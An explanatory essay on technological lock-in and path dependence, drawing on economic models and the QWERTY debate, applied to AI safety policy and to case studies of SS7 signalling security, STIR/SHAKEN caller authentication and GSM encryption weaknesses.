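# Can early AI platforms lock in safety properties?

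## Why an early technical choice can be hard to change

Lock-in occurs when people keep using a weaker version of a technology even though they know of a better one that works, because switching takes a lot of money or effort or requires many parties to move together. Economists began studying it in the 1980s, in cases such as typewriter keyboards, railway gauges and video recorders. They usually treat it as one possible result of path dependence, where the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on which option is best.

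The same reasoning now appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies supply the models on which many other firms build their products. Some of their early decisions concern safety properties, which are features of a system, or of how people build, test or run it, that reduce harm. Early adoption might fix a good safety property in place as easily as a bad one. The question is which of these choices are likely to last, and how far later companies and regulators can change them.

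### Practices, interfaces and tests

Practices, interfaces and tests can all become fixed early. A practice is something a company does, such as checking a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. An interface is a set of rules for connecting separately built systems, such as the Model Context Protocol, which links AI models to outside tools and data. A test is a way of measuring a model, such as a set of requests that developers use to see whether it refuses to help with a crime.

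Company practices, tests and interfaces differ in how many parties must act to change them. A company can change its own practice without asking anyone, unless a law or contract requires it to keep that practice. Changing an interface takes at least two parties, since a system built to the new rules may not be able to exchange messages with one built to the old. Tests fall in between. A developer can run any test it likes, but a score means little to outsiders unless other developers report scores on the same test, and a new test breaks the comparison with earlier models.

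The interface between computers or telephones is usually a protocol, an agreed set of rules for the form and order of messages. Two safety properties matter most here. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Authentication proves that a party is who it says it is. A protocol can provide either without the other, so an encrypted call can still reach an impostor. Adding either property later means changing the equipment at both ends. Telephone networks set up calls by exchanging messages, known as signalling, and the two ends of that exchange often belong to different companies.

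### What holds a version in place

A network effect exists when a product is worth more to each user as more others use it. The economic history article *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge, the distance between the rails, which is more valuable to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use the same one. A switching cost is whatever a user must spend or give up to change product or supplier. It can arise without a network effect, as when someone has twenty years of accounts in a program nobody else uses. The installed base is the stock of devices, software and users already committed to a version. A specification becomes a de facto standard when it spreads through use, without the backing of a law or formal standards body.

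W. Brian Arthur, an economist at Stanford, built the best-known model of how such a standard wins. He set it out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a paper issued by the Austrian research institute IIASA. According to IIASA, the paper conflicted so much with orthodox economics that it took six years and 14 rewrites to be published in a journal, as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

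This example uses small numbers in place of the letters in Arthur's model. Two technologies, A and B, compete for a long line of adopters. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter of a technology makes it worth 0.1 more to the next person, because experience improves it or there are more people to share it with.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter who prefers A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |
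| Adopter who prefers B | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |

People arrive one at a time, in random order. Each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival. Suppose that chance puts A ahead by 21. Someone who prefers B still values it 2 more than A on taste alone, but A's lead is worth 2.1, so they take A. Everyone after them does too, so the lead keeps growing. Likewise, every later adopter takes B once it leads by more than 20.

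If each arrival is like a coin toss, one technology's lead is certain to reach 21 eventually, after an average of 441 arrivals (21 squared). An observer who knows everybody's tastes can therefore predict that one technology will win, but not which one, because that depends on the order of arrival. If A gets ten ahead early on, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 74%. Arthur calls such things "historical small events", meaning whatever lies outside the observer's knowledge.

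The worse technology can win. Arthur shows this with a simpler version in which all adopters are alike and the technologies improve at different rates. Suppose A starts at 10 and gains 0.1 with each adopter, while B starts at 8 and would gain 0.2. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 100 adopters, A is worth 20. B would be worth 28 if those 100 people had chosen it, but the next person still chooses A because the untried B is worth only 8.

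Modest subsidies do little to change this. If A leads by 60 in the example with two types of adopter, it is worth 4 more than B even to those who prefer B, and 8 more to the rest. A subsidy of 1 for B would change nobody's choice, while a subsidy of 9 would move everybody to B and, if it lasted long enough, drive A out. Arthur describes policy as standing on a razor-edge, and suggests that a government might do better to pay for early exploration of promising technologies that few people have adopted.

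All this depends on assumptions that do not always hold. If the benefits of further adoption run out and each technology's quality levels off, the two can share the market permanently. Adopters in Arthur's model also ignore what later adopters will do. Real buyers of a standard do try to guess, and Arthur found in the 1989 article that rational expectations about later choices can make lock-in worse, since people may join the side they expect to win.

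Arthur thought the most common real case differed from all of these models. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and machinery have adapted to it. His examples were the programming language FORTRAN, the gauge of British railways and American colour television. This is probably the most important case for safety, because the conditions include attackers' skill and equipment. A protection that was adequate when engineers chose it can become inadequate as attackers improve, even if the protection itself stays the same.

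### The trouble with moving first

In Arthur's model, adopters choose once and never reconsider. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers users who can move from an old standard to a new one. If they have to move gradually, the first to switch bear more than their share of the incompatibility, because for a time few others use the new standard. Users may therefore stay with the old standard even though they would be better off moving together, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia.

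In a hypothetical example, 100 operators of small telephone networks all run an old version of a protocol. A safer version costs 30 to install and is worth 1 to an operator for each other operator that has it. The first operator to switch pays 30 for no immediate benefit, and the second pays 30 for a benefit of 1. If all 100 switch, each gets a benefit of 99 and comes out 69 ahead, for a total gain of 6,900. But while the others keep the old version, each operator does best by keeping it too, so the old version can survive even if every operator is well informed and open to change.

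In this example, a sponsor or a regulator could get the operators to move. An operator that considers only how many others have already moved will gain by moving once 31 have. A sponsor could cover the early movers' losses, which fall from 30 for the first to 1 for the thirtieth and total 465. That is small compared with the 6,900, but the sponsor would have to pay it before anyone benefited. A regulator could instead order everyone to install the safer version by the same date.

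*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists four routes that need no such order. Users can adopt one by one, negotiate in a standards organisation, follow a leader, or rely on converters and on using several systems at once. The leader's size matters a good deal. If one company owned 40 of the 100 networks, it would gain 9 on each of them by moving alone, and every remaining operator would then gain at least 10 by following.

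Converters get round the problem by letting old and new technologies work together. Backward compatibility does something similar within a single product. The new version still works with equipment made for the old one, so users can upgrade without losing contact with those who haven't. But as long as both parties still accept the old version, an attacker may be able to make them fall back to it, which security engineers call a downgrade attack. An operator who adopts a safer version can therefore remain exposed through the older one.

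Farrell and Saloner also described the opposite failure, excess momentum, in which a market switches standards too quickly. New users may rush to a new standard without considering the loss to people left with old equipment. The two economists added that a seller can exploit these effects, since a temporary price cut may keep a rival out permanently.

### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

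The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In his account, the typebars of Christopher Sholes's early typewriter jammed when struck in quick succession, so Sholes moved the keys out of alphabetical order to reduce the clashes. The arms maker Remington took on the machine in 1873 and finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs without typebars didn't need the layout. Some of them came with the "Ideal" keyboard, which had one row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the makers of those rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

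David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Its teachers adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the beginning. A typewriter was then useful only with a typist who knew its layout, which David calls technical interrelatedness. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists learned QWERTY, and the system became cheaper for the next office, which is an economy of scale. A typist's training was hard to undo, while manufacturers could rearrange their keys at falling cost, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Few employers had reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another job.

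David concluded that competition had pushed the industry too early into "the wrong system". This conclusion depends on there having been a better one, and David pointed to the keyboard layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that the gain in speed from Dvorak's keyboard covered the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of the typist's return to full-time work.

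Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, re-examined the typing experiments in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. The Navy study had serious faults. Its Dvorak and QWERTY groups were not comparable. The researchers compared the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days of training, but for the QWERTY group they compared averages of the first four and last four days, which made its improvement look smaller than it was. Dvorak himself apparently helped oversee the work. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of omitting inconvenient facts, including some about the man who ran a 1956 government typing study.

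The Navy figures are too weak to support David's argument, but that does not prove that the two layouts are equally good. David also mentions that the Apple IIc computer had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard to something close to Dvorak's, and he doubted that many people would use it. This is another problem for his case, because the switch let people typing at home change layouts without waiting for manufacturers or employers. If few people changed even then, either the habit was hard to break or the gain was small.

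### When survival is not lock-in

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that economists use "path dependence" for three different claims, and that evidence for the weaker two is often taken as evidence for the strongest. They illustrate the claims with the contest between the VHS and Beta video recorder formats, which VHS won.

- First-degree path dependence: an early choice has lasting effects and does no harm. If VHS and Beta were equally good, it made no difference which of them won.
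- Second-degree path dependence: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this when making it. Had Beta shown its advantages only after VHS had taken the market, buyers might feel regret, though they had made no error on the information they had.
- Third-degree path dependence: people take or keep the worse option although somebody knows of a better one and there is a feasible way to reach it. This would apply if switching to Beta were known to be worth more than it cost and everyone stayed with VHS all the same.

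The examples are hypothetical, and Liebowitz and Margolis deny that VHS was actually the worse format. They argue that only the remediable error counts against the usual economic assumption that people do the best they can with what they have. They also set a demanding standard for "feasible", because they treat the cost of bringing people together like any other cost. If organising the 100 operators cost more than the 6,900 they stood to gain, leaving them alone would be the efficient result.

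Long survival alone therefore does not prove lock-in. Suppose there were only 21 operators instead of 100. Each could then have at most 20 partners on the safer version, which would still cost 30, so every operator would be 10 worse off even if they all moved together. An outside observer would see the same thing in both cases, with operators keeping the old version for years although a better one is available. A firm with old machinery can be in the same position. If, for each unit of output, the old machine costs 5 to run and a new one costs 4 to run and 3 to buy, it makes sense to keep the old machine until it wears out.

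Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how often somebody can profit from ending a bad arrangement. Liebowitz and Margolis expect that losses will prompt people to look for a better arrangement, and that an owner or a large firm will often find one. David stressed that nobody had designed or owned the whole system of machines, typists and typing schools. He later objected in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that the critics had also misjudged the policy lessons of path dependence, which are subtler than they supposed.

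Safety is a harder case than keyboards because the people harmed may not be the ones choosing the technology. A faster keyboard benefits the typist and the employer, who also choose it, but the victim of a forged call had no say in what equipment the telephone companies bought. An old version can therefore be the cheapest choice for every company that runs it and still leave society worse off than replacing it would. Liebowitz and Margolis define their strongest case by total social benefit, so their framework can account for this harm. But the companies' own costs and benefits are not enough to determine whether a change was worth making.

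Predictions of lock-in also deserve some suspicion. The European Commission once forecast that Microsoft's Media Player would dominate rival music and video players. Because the forecast proved badly wrong, *Unlocking Technology* (Spulber, 2008) uses it as an example of flawed reasoning about technology markets.

### The argument applied to AI

The most prominent use of this reasoning in AI policy is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after the state's governor asked three scholars in 2024 for advice on the most capable AI models. The report argues that early choices about design and governance create lasting path dependence, and uses the internet as its example. The internet's first protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another. As early as 1976, an article in a computing journal counted 339 computer-related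 crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and discussed how to improve security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The weaknesses remained after Morris was convicted. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the flaws had become locked in by 2002, when a study for the US military described how many kinds of companies and users now had a stake in the network.

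The history shows that people knew of the danger and that it persisted, but it is weaker evidence that a safer internet was practical. According to the 1976 article, security was very difficult to achieve on most operating systems of the day, so the insecure design seems more like something people regretted in hindsight than an error someone could have corrected. The report's figures for the damage also don't fit together well. Bommasani and colleagues cite millions of dollars a year in economic damage and security breaches, then consumer losses between 0.9% and 4.1% of GDP, which for the United States would mean at least hundreds of billions of dollars. They acknowledge that AI differs from the internet, since developers can test a model in isolation and keep more control over its release. Both differences should make early mistakes easier to correct.

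A second body of work compares AI with other industries that had to make separate systems or rules fit together. Faveri, Shank and colleagues cover nanotechnology, European environmental data, telecommunications and the architecture of the internet in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025, published online in 2026), which received funding from Google's charitable arm. In a summary of the four cases, *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (2025), they conclude that it takes considerably more effort to connect incompatible systems once they are entrenched than to agree on standards early. Their best example is the International Telegraph Convention of 1865, where delegates from twenty nations agreed on common standards while the telegraph was still spreading.

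In one of their cases, however, the early standard itself became a problem. In 2007 the European Union adopted INSPIRE, a directive meant to make environmental data from all member states compatible, with detailed specifications for fixed datasets. Networks of sensors that report continuously came later. The Netherlands had to build costly software to bridge its air quality systems, and the European Parliament's evaluation criticised the rules as too prescriptive. Faveri and colleagues conclude that standards should come early and remain adaptable. This advice is sensible but difficult to follow, because much of a standard's value comes from staying the same. Four chosen cases cannot show how often early agreement succeeds, and compatibility is a different goal from safety.

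Lock-in can also affect AI users' habits. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's argument to users who accept an AI system's output without checking it. This may be a reasonable way for each person to save time, but if most people do it, the shared standard of accuracy falls, and a single careful user can do little to restore it. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off, and looks to institutions and professional norms for a solution. The argument is theoretical and does not measure whether this has happened.

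Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also counts path dependence and lock-in among the forces that will shape AI, but lists them alongside public opposition and political conflict. Jedlička finds it implausible that small harms would build up without resistance, because people notice what is happening to them and organise. The economists' models leave out campaigns, lawsuits and votes, each of which can in practice end an arrangement that the market would have kept.

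### Acting early and acting late

The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet foresee which changes it will need. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so much a part of economic and social life that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later over decisions that depend on a correct forecast. Bommasani and colleagues quote a similar "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific report on AI safety, in which measures taken on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared.

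The dilemma is weaker when somebody already knows the danger and has a remedy that works. Something other than ignorance must then explain the delay. Four questions help identify the cause, and they apply equally to a telephone network and to a test for AI models.

1. When was a safer alternative known and workable? The two dates can lie years apart, since a published design may still need affordable equipment. Before the later of them, the weaker version may simply have been the best on offer.
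2. How long did the weaker version stay in use after that? Counting from the day engineers first installed it would blame them for years in which they had nothing better.
3. What kept it there? Operators who are each waiting for the others need a common date or a leader, whereas a company facing a large bill of its own needs money or time. It is also possible that the change was not worth its cost.
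4. Who or what ended it? A law, a dominant company, a public scandal or the ordinary wearing out of equipment may each have done so, and some weaker versions are still in use.

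## Telephone signalling and caller ID

Signalling System No. 7 (SS7) is a set of protocols that telephone companies use to exchange information and route calls and text messages between their networks. Every phone network in the world connects to it, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group. SS7 has no built-in authentication or encryption, so outsiders who gain access can track phones and intercept messages. Caller ID has a related weakness, because callers can make a false number appear on the other person's screen. The United States has tried to fix caller ID by law since 2019, but has left SS7 security mostly to the telephone companies.

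### A network for operators that trusted each other

Phone operators use SS7 heavily when people travel. When a customer of a French operator lands in Brazil and turns on a phone, the Brazilian operator has no record of the customer, so it sends a message to the French operator, which confirms the account and records where the phone now is. When somebody in France calls, the French operator uses that record to route the call to Brazil. Operators therefore have good reasons to ask each other where a phone is and to report that it has moved. SS7 handles this exchange for 2G and 3G phones, and a newer system called Diameter handles it for 4G.

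Engineers developed SS7 in the 1970s, and it became a standard in the 1980s. GSMA's *SS7* (2025), an article by the mobile operators' trade association, describes state-owned networks with tightly controlled access, whose operators assumed they could trust one another. EFF adds that monopolies dominated the industry and that modern encryption and authentication were not yet in wide use. Anyone who could send an SS7 message was almost certainly another telephone company. Checking the sender's identity would have cost money and caught very few impostors, so leaving the check out was probably reasonable at the time.

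The omission was harder to justify in the 1990s and 2000s, when standards bodies added protocols for roaming, text messages and mobile data. According to EFF, security was still not a concern. Meanwhile, governments opened telephone markets to competition, and many more companies gained access to the signalling network. To send SS7 messages, a company needs a global title, a number that identifies a piece of equipment on that network. Each operator has several, and some lease global titles to other firms, whose messages then appear to come from the operator. SS7 fits the pattern Arthur thought most common, in which a technology suits the conditions at first and stays in use after they have changed.

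An attacker with access to the signalling network can locate a phone or redirect its calls and texts. Many companies send login codes by text, so an intercepted message can give a thief access to a bank account. The victim may notice nothing. In comments to the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the privacy group EPIC (2024) contrasted this with a SIM swap, in which a criminal moves the victim's number to another phone and the victim's own phone loses service.

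It is hard to tell how often such attacks happen. EPIC cites a 2018 estimate that attackers could intercept nine out of ten text messages, but the estimate doesn't measure how many they did intercept. Kevin Briggs, a telecoms specialist at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told the FCC in 2024 of reports that attackers had tracked one person in the United States in March 2022 and three more the next month. In 2023, the research group Citizen Lab described a larger campaign, in which networks in Saudi Arabia sent millions of location requests over several months for the phones of Saudi users travelling in the United States. Even this campaign may have involved fairly few people, since the networks requested each phone's location several times an hour. At three requests an hour for four months, a million requests would cover about 116 phones.

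### Why 4G did not end the problem

Diameter, a newer protocol than SS7, can run over encrypted links on which each side proves its identity. But operators may leave this protection off, and EFF reports that Diameter has many of the same security problems as SS7, including location tracking.

SS7 also stayed in service. Most operators remain connected to it for international roaming, even if they have shut down their own 2G and 3G networks, and attackers can use that connection to reach customers who never travel. EPIC cites research showing that phones on upgraded networks may also switch to older protocols to make a call or send a text. Attackers with fake base stations exploit a separate weakness in the 2G radio link between a phone and a mast.

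An operator that cut its SS7 connection would protect its customers, but they could no longer roam on networks that still needed SS7. Each operator's best choice therefore depends on what operators in other countries do, which is the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described. A national regulator has limited power to fix this because it cannot make foreign companies switch on the same day.

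### Filters, recommendations and an inquiry

Operators have mostly responded with firewalls, which filter out suspicious signalling messages. A firewall can reject any message of a type that should never come from another network. But a request for information about a roaming phone may be legitimate, so the firewall has to check the circumstances before accepting or rejecting it.

In the United States, this work has been largely voluntary. An FCC advisory council recommended protective practices in 2018, and the FCC's chairman announced in 2020 that the industry had made progress on Diameter. EPIC argued in 2024 that attackers were still exploiting the weaknesses, whether or not operators had widely adopted the council's advice.

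The FCC opened an inquiry into SS7 and Diameter security in March 2024 but proposed no rules. Commsrisk's *US Asks about the Need to Harden SS7 and Diameter Security* reduced the inquiry to four questions: whether anyone had used SS7 or Diameter to track Americans within the US, whether anyone had leased a US operator's global title for surveillance, which of the earlier recommendations operators were following, and whether the controls on leasing were sufficient.

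Verizon, T-Mobile, AT&T and their trade association replied that their firewalls were, in EFF's summary, working perfectly, and that they needed neither audits nor a requirement to report success rates. The incidents Briggs described date from 2022, so they do not strictly disprove this, but outsiders cannot check the claim without an audit. CISA commissioned an independent expert report on the subject in 2022 and let a senator's staff read it, but had not published it by the time of the inquiry. EPIC asked for mandatory reporting and audits, and argued that the FCC already had relevant powers over carriers' practices.

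The UK regulator, Ofcom, went further in April 2025 by banning operators from leasing out their global titles. The ban applied immediately to new leases and a year later to most existing ones. It closes one way into the network, but it does not bind operators abroad, so a surveillance firm can look for a lease in another country. The ban also does not add authentication to SS7, so an operator that abuses its own global title, or a hacker who takes control of one, can still send messages that other networks will accept.

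### How a provider signs a call

Caller ID is unreliable because the calling side supplies the number that appears on the recipient's phone. A business can legitimately use this to show its main number on every outgoing call, but fraudsters use it to pose as a bank or a neighbour. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) cites an estimate that illegal robocalls (automated calls) cost the US economy $13.5 billion in 2020 through fraud, nuisance and wasted time.

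The US remedy is STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which the caller's telephone company vouches for the number with a digital signature. It combines a set of internet protocols, STIR, with an industry specification, SHAKEN, for how telephone companies should use them. The industry set up the system in 2018, and the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how it works.

1. The dentist's provider first obtains a certificate, a digital document that confirms its identity and its right to sign calls. A company called iconectiv checks that the provider qualifies and gives it a token. The provider presents the token to one of 11 approved certification authorities, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire, so the provider must come back with a valid token to get new ones.
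2. When the dentist dials, the provider chooses an attestation level, which states how much it can vouch for. Level A means that it knows the customer and has established that the customer may use the number. With level B, it knows the customer but has not established a right to the number. Level C means only that the call entered its network at a certain point, as with a call from abroad.
3. The provider puts its name, the calling number and the level into a small file, signs the file with a secret key, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call. It also attaches the address of a matching public key.
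4. The set-up message travels to the patient's provider, often through other companies' networks.
5. The patient's provider uses the public key to check the signature. If somebody changed the number in the signed file along the way, the check fails. The provider can use the result, together with the attestation level, to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

A level A signature doesn't indicate a call's purpose. A fraudster with a properly registered number can get one, although investigators can then use it to identify the company that let the call in. The levels are still somewhat informative. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, reports in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* that robocalls made up 1.6% of calls signed at level A and 7.8% of those signed at level C. But among the ten signing companies with the highest share of robocalls, 71% of calls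 were signed at level A.

Some of those judgements are wrong. A provider cannot have confirmed a customer's right to an invalid number, yet TransNexus' *Reply comments on FCC proposed rules for non-IP SHAKEN* report that certain top-tier carriers gave an A to 8% of calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025, and that other carriers gave one to 57%. Haraburda (2026), in *What Telco Must Do Next on STIR/SHAKEN*, gives a figure of up to 13% for 2025. Criminals can also get an undeserved A by using a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and places calls from inside a carrier's own network.

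### Where the signature gets lost

The signed file travels in a part of the set-up message that exists only on Internet Protocol (IP) networks. Older telephone networks, which often set up calls with SS7, have nowhere to put the file, so it is lost when the dentist's call crosses one of them. A modern network further along the route can't recover it. That network can sign the call again, but it can't verify the dentist, so it can accurately give only a C.

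A small share of old networks can strip the signature from a much larger share of calls. Suppose, as a simplification, that each call crosses three randomly selected networks. If 80% of all networks are modern, only 51% of calls keep their signature the whole way (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If 90% are modern, 73% do. Raising the modern share from 50% to 60% would therefore preserve the signature on about another 9% of all calls, while converting the last tenth of networks would preserve it on another 27%.

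Companies that have paid for the new system therefore get only part of the benefit while others keep old equipment. The patient's phone provider usually cannot tell whether an unsigned call lost its signature on the way or never had one. The FCC says this leads providers to block honest calls or label them as spam. TransNexus says in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* that it suspects some companies route calls over old equipment on purpose, to hide that they signed them.

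### An exemption without an end date

Congress made STIR/SHAKEN compulsory with the TRACED Act of December 2019. Providers had to use it in the IP parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, but in the older parts they had to take only "reasonable measures" towards an effective system. Congress also ordered the FCC to give providers that relied on older equipment a delay until a protocol for that equipment had been developed and was "reasonably available".

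In 2020 the FCC let providers either upgrade their older networks to IP or show that they were taking part in industry efforts to develop a solution for those networks. Providers that chose the second option were exempt until the FCC accepted that a working solution existed, so owners of old equipment had little reason to hurry.

The FCC handled most other exemptions more strictly. Its 2025 review, *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions*, lists an extension to June 2023 for small providers (those with up to 100,000 lines) and one to June 2022 for services about to close. In 2021 the FCC shortened the extension by a year for small providers with no network facilities of their own, because it found them a likely source of illegal robocalls. By December 2025 only two of these hardship extensions remained, for small satellite services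 and for providers unable to obtain a token. Providers claimed that they could not get a token in 105 filings, about 1% of those in the FCC's database.

Nearly all the exemptions with a fixed end date have therefore ended. The exemption for older networks, which covers the largest gap, has no end date and is still in force. The original deadline also did not cover companies that only pass calls along. In 2022 the FCC extended the duty to companies that bring in calls from abroad, and in 2023 it extended it to other intermediaries.

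By May 2022, the industry standards group ATIS and others had proposed specific designs for signing calls on older networks, and the FCC asked whether it should require one. It did not propose a rule until April 2025. According to Mondaq's summary, *FCC Rulemaking Targets the Non-IP Caller ID Authentication Gap*, the rule would give providers two years to finish moving to IP or adopt an approved method for their older equipment. The FCC asked for comments on three ATIS standards. One carries the signed information inside the older network's own messages, while the other two send it over the internet to a server, where the receiving provider can collect it.

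Opponents argued that such a rule would discourage companies from upgrading, according to Mondaq's *Industry Groups Weigh in on Non-IP Call Authentication*. Their concern has some basis, because money spent on extending the life of an old network could go towards replacing it, and the FCC itself calls a complete move to IP the best solution. But by then the exemption had given companies nearly four years beyond the first deadline to make that move. TransNexus, which sells signing software, supported the rule.

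### How many calls arrive signed

The two most widely quoted sets of figures measure different things. TransNexus measures the share of calls that still carry a signature when they reach their destination. That share was 44.4% in its December 2025 figures, which come from well over a hundred providers that use its software. TNS, a company that analyses calls for carriers, measured traffic by the type of carrier at each end. In 2025, 85% of the traffic between seven of the largest US carriers was signed, but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones was (TNS, 2026).

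| Period | Share signed | Calls counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 85% | Traffic between seven of the largest carriers | TNS |
| 2025 | 17.5% | Traffic between smaller carriers | TNS |
| December 2025 | 44.4% | Calls reaching TransNexus customers | TransNexus |
| August 2026 | 54.8% | Calls reaching TransNexus customers | TransNexus |

These numbers are compatible, because TransNexus's figure includes calls between carriers of every size. Neither comes from a random sample of American calls, and a stricter rule would help both firms sell their products. TNS launched a service for moving small carriers to IP a month before it published its report.

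The trends also differ. The share among the largest carriers was already 85% in 2023 (TNS, 2024), so it did not rise in two years. The TransNexus figure fell to 38.0% in September 2025, the lowest in 18 months according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, and then climbed to 54.8% by August 2026. TransNexus described that as its highest reading so far, but still far short of what the system needs to deliver its full benefits.

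Membership in the system is a poor measure of how well it protects people who answer the phone. The September low came while companies were joining in record numbers. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), the industry body that runs the system, added more than 550 providers in 2025, most of them between June and September. By the end of the year the system had more than 1,900 members. The new providers joined because the FCC had ordered providers to sign with their own certificates instead of borrowing someone else's. A provider that had borrowed a certificate would have counted as a new member without any new calls arriving signed. Even a provider that had never signed before would make no difference on routes that still crossed old equipment.

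### Who should pay for the upgrade

TNS says small carriers lag behind large ones because they have been slow to replace old networks. But the rural carriers' trade association, NTCA (2022), told the FCC that other operators' old equipment, further along the route, was preventing its members from authenticating calls. Both accounts can be true, because the share of signed calls doesn't show whose equipment lost the missing signatures.

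The association represents about 850 companies and cooperatives, according to NTCA (2025). It did not oppose the 2025 proposal. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) reports that the association considered the methods for older networks good enough to use and asked the FCC to require one within 18 to 24 months. In return, it wanted rules to share the costs fairly and support for rural carriers that move to IP. According to Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs*, the association objected to paying a disproportionate share of the costs while larger carriers benefit.

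The objection has merit because much of the benefit goes to other people. A rural carrier that replaces an old switch gets signatures to more of its own customers, but it also protects people elsewhere and makes the larger carriers' investment more useful. It may gain little if the next operator on the route still has old equipment. Membership of the signing system is cheap compared with replacing a switch. STI-GA charges the smallest providers $450 for 2026 and the largest $97,500.

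In May 2026, NTCA called funding the key to finishing the move to IP (NTCA, 2026). It asked the FCC to keep an existing subsidy for rural carriers and turn it into a transition fund. The FCC was also considering ending the charges that carriers pay one another for handling calls, and some rural carriers depend on that income. NTCA argued that ending both the charges and the subsidy without a replacement would hinder the upgrade the FCC wanted. In the hypothetical case of the 100 operators, a sponsor could start the move by covering the first operators' losses. Here, the last carriers to move need the most help, and their conversion is worth more as more of the network converts.

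### New rules and old switches

On 20 May 2026 the FCC proposed a second, wider set of changes. It wants providers to examine more closely the companies that send them traffic. It would also write the three attestation levels into its rules, with conditions for using each, and repeal some of the remaining exemptions. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), providers would have to block unsigned IP calls at every point on the route. That would penalise companies that fail to sign, because their customers' calls would not get through. As of early December 2026 the FCC appears to have issued no final order on this proposal or on the 2025 one for older networks.

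The FCC has meanwhile used its power to exclude companies. Providers may accept calls only from companies that have filed in the FCC's robocall database, so losing that filing can cut a company off. In November 2026 the FCC ordered all US providers to stop taking traffic from eight companies that had ignored requests to help trace illegal calls (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026). Six days later it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, *Fed up with robocalls?*, 2026). The new rules also require internet-based phone companies to make national security certifications before they can get numbers directly (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*).

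Exclusion works imperfectly. In December 2024 the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 faulty filings from its database. STI-GA then searched its own members for the companies behind them and found only 52 candidates for removal. Some companies had a second filing under another name, and others quickly filed again. By the end of 2025 only seven had faced losing their signing tokens as a result, whereas 99 providers lost theirs that year for not paying their fees. Excluding bad companies also doesn't help when a legitimate call loses its signature on an old switch.

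The old switches may disappear for other reasons. The FCC (2026) notes that they are increasingly obsolete, spare parts are scarce and the technicians who understand them are retiring. In October 2025 the FCC proposed ending, by 31 December 2028, certain duties that require established local telephone companies to connect with competitors. Many of these duties date from the era of the older technology. Operators may then replace their equipment because they can no longer repair it or have less reason to keep it. Signed calls would get through as a by-product, perhaps a decade after the industry first agreed how to sign them.

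## Encryption on second-generation mobile networks

GSM is the second-generation (2G) mobile phone standard. European engineers designed it in the 1980s, and the first network opened in 1991. It encrypts calls and texts on the radio link between a phone and the nearest mast, or base station. Two early design choices still cause trouble. A phone has to prove its identity to the network, but the network doesn't have to prove its own. The network also chooses the cipher, or encryption method. Later generations fixed much of this, but phones kept 2G as a fallback, so attackers with radio equipment near the victim can still exploit the old weaknesses without access to SS7.

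### How a phone joins a 2G network

Each SIM card holds a secret key, and the operator keeps a copy. The SIM card and the operator both use this key when the phone connects.

1. The network sends the phone a random number.
2. The SIM card combines that number with its secret key to calculate a short reply and a session key, which is a temporary key for encrypting traffic.
3. The phone sends the reply. The operator does the same calculation and accepts the phone if the two replies match. Both sides now have the session key, although neither has sent it over the air.
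4. The network tells the phone which cipher to use. It can pick any that the phone supports, or no encryption at all.

This protects the operator against people who make calls on someone else's account, but it does not expose a fake base station. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *On cellular encryption* (2013) that whoever runs the fake station also picks the cipher and can turn encryption off. According to Google, users cannot see whether their connection is encrypted.

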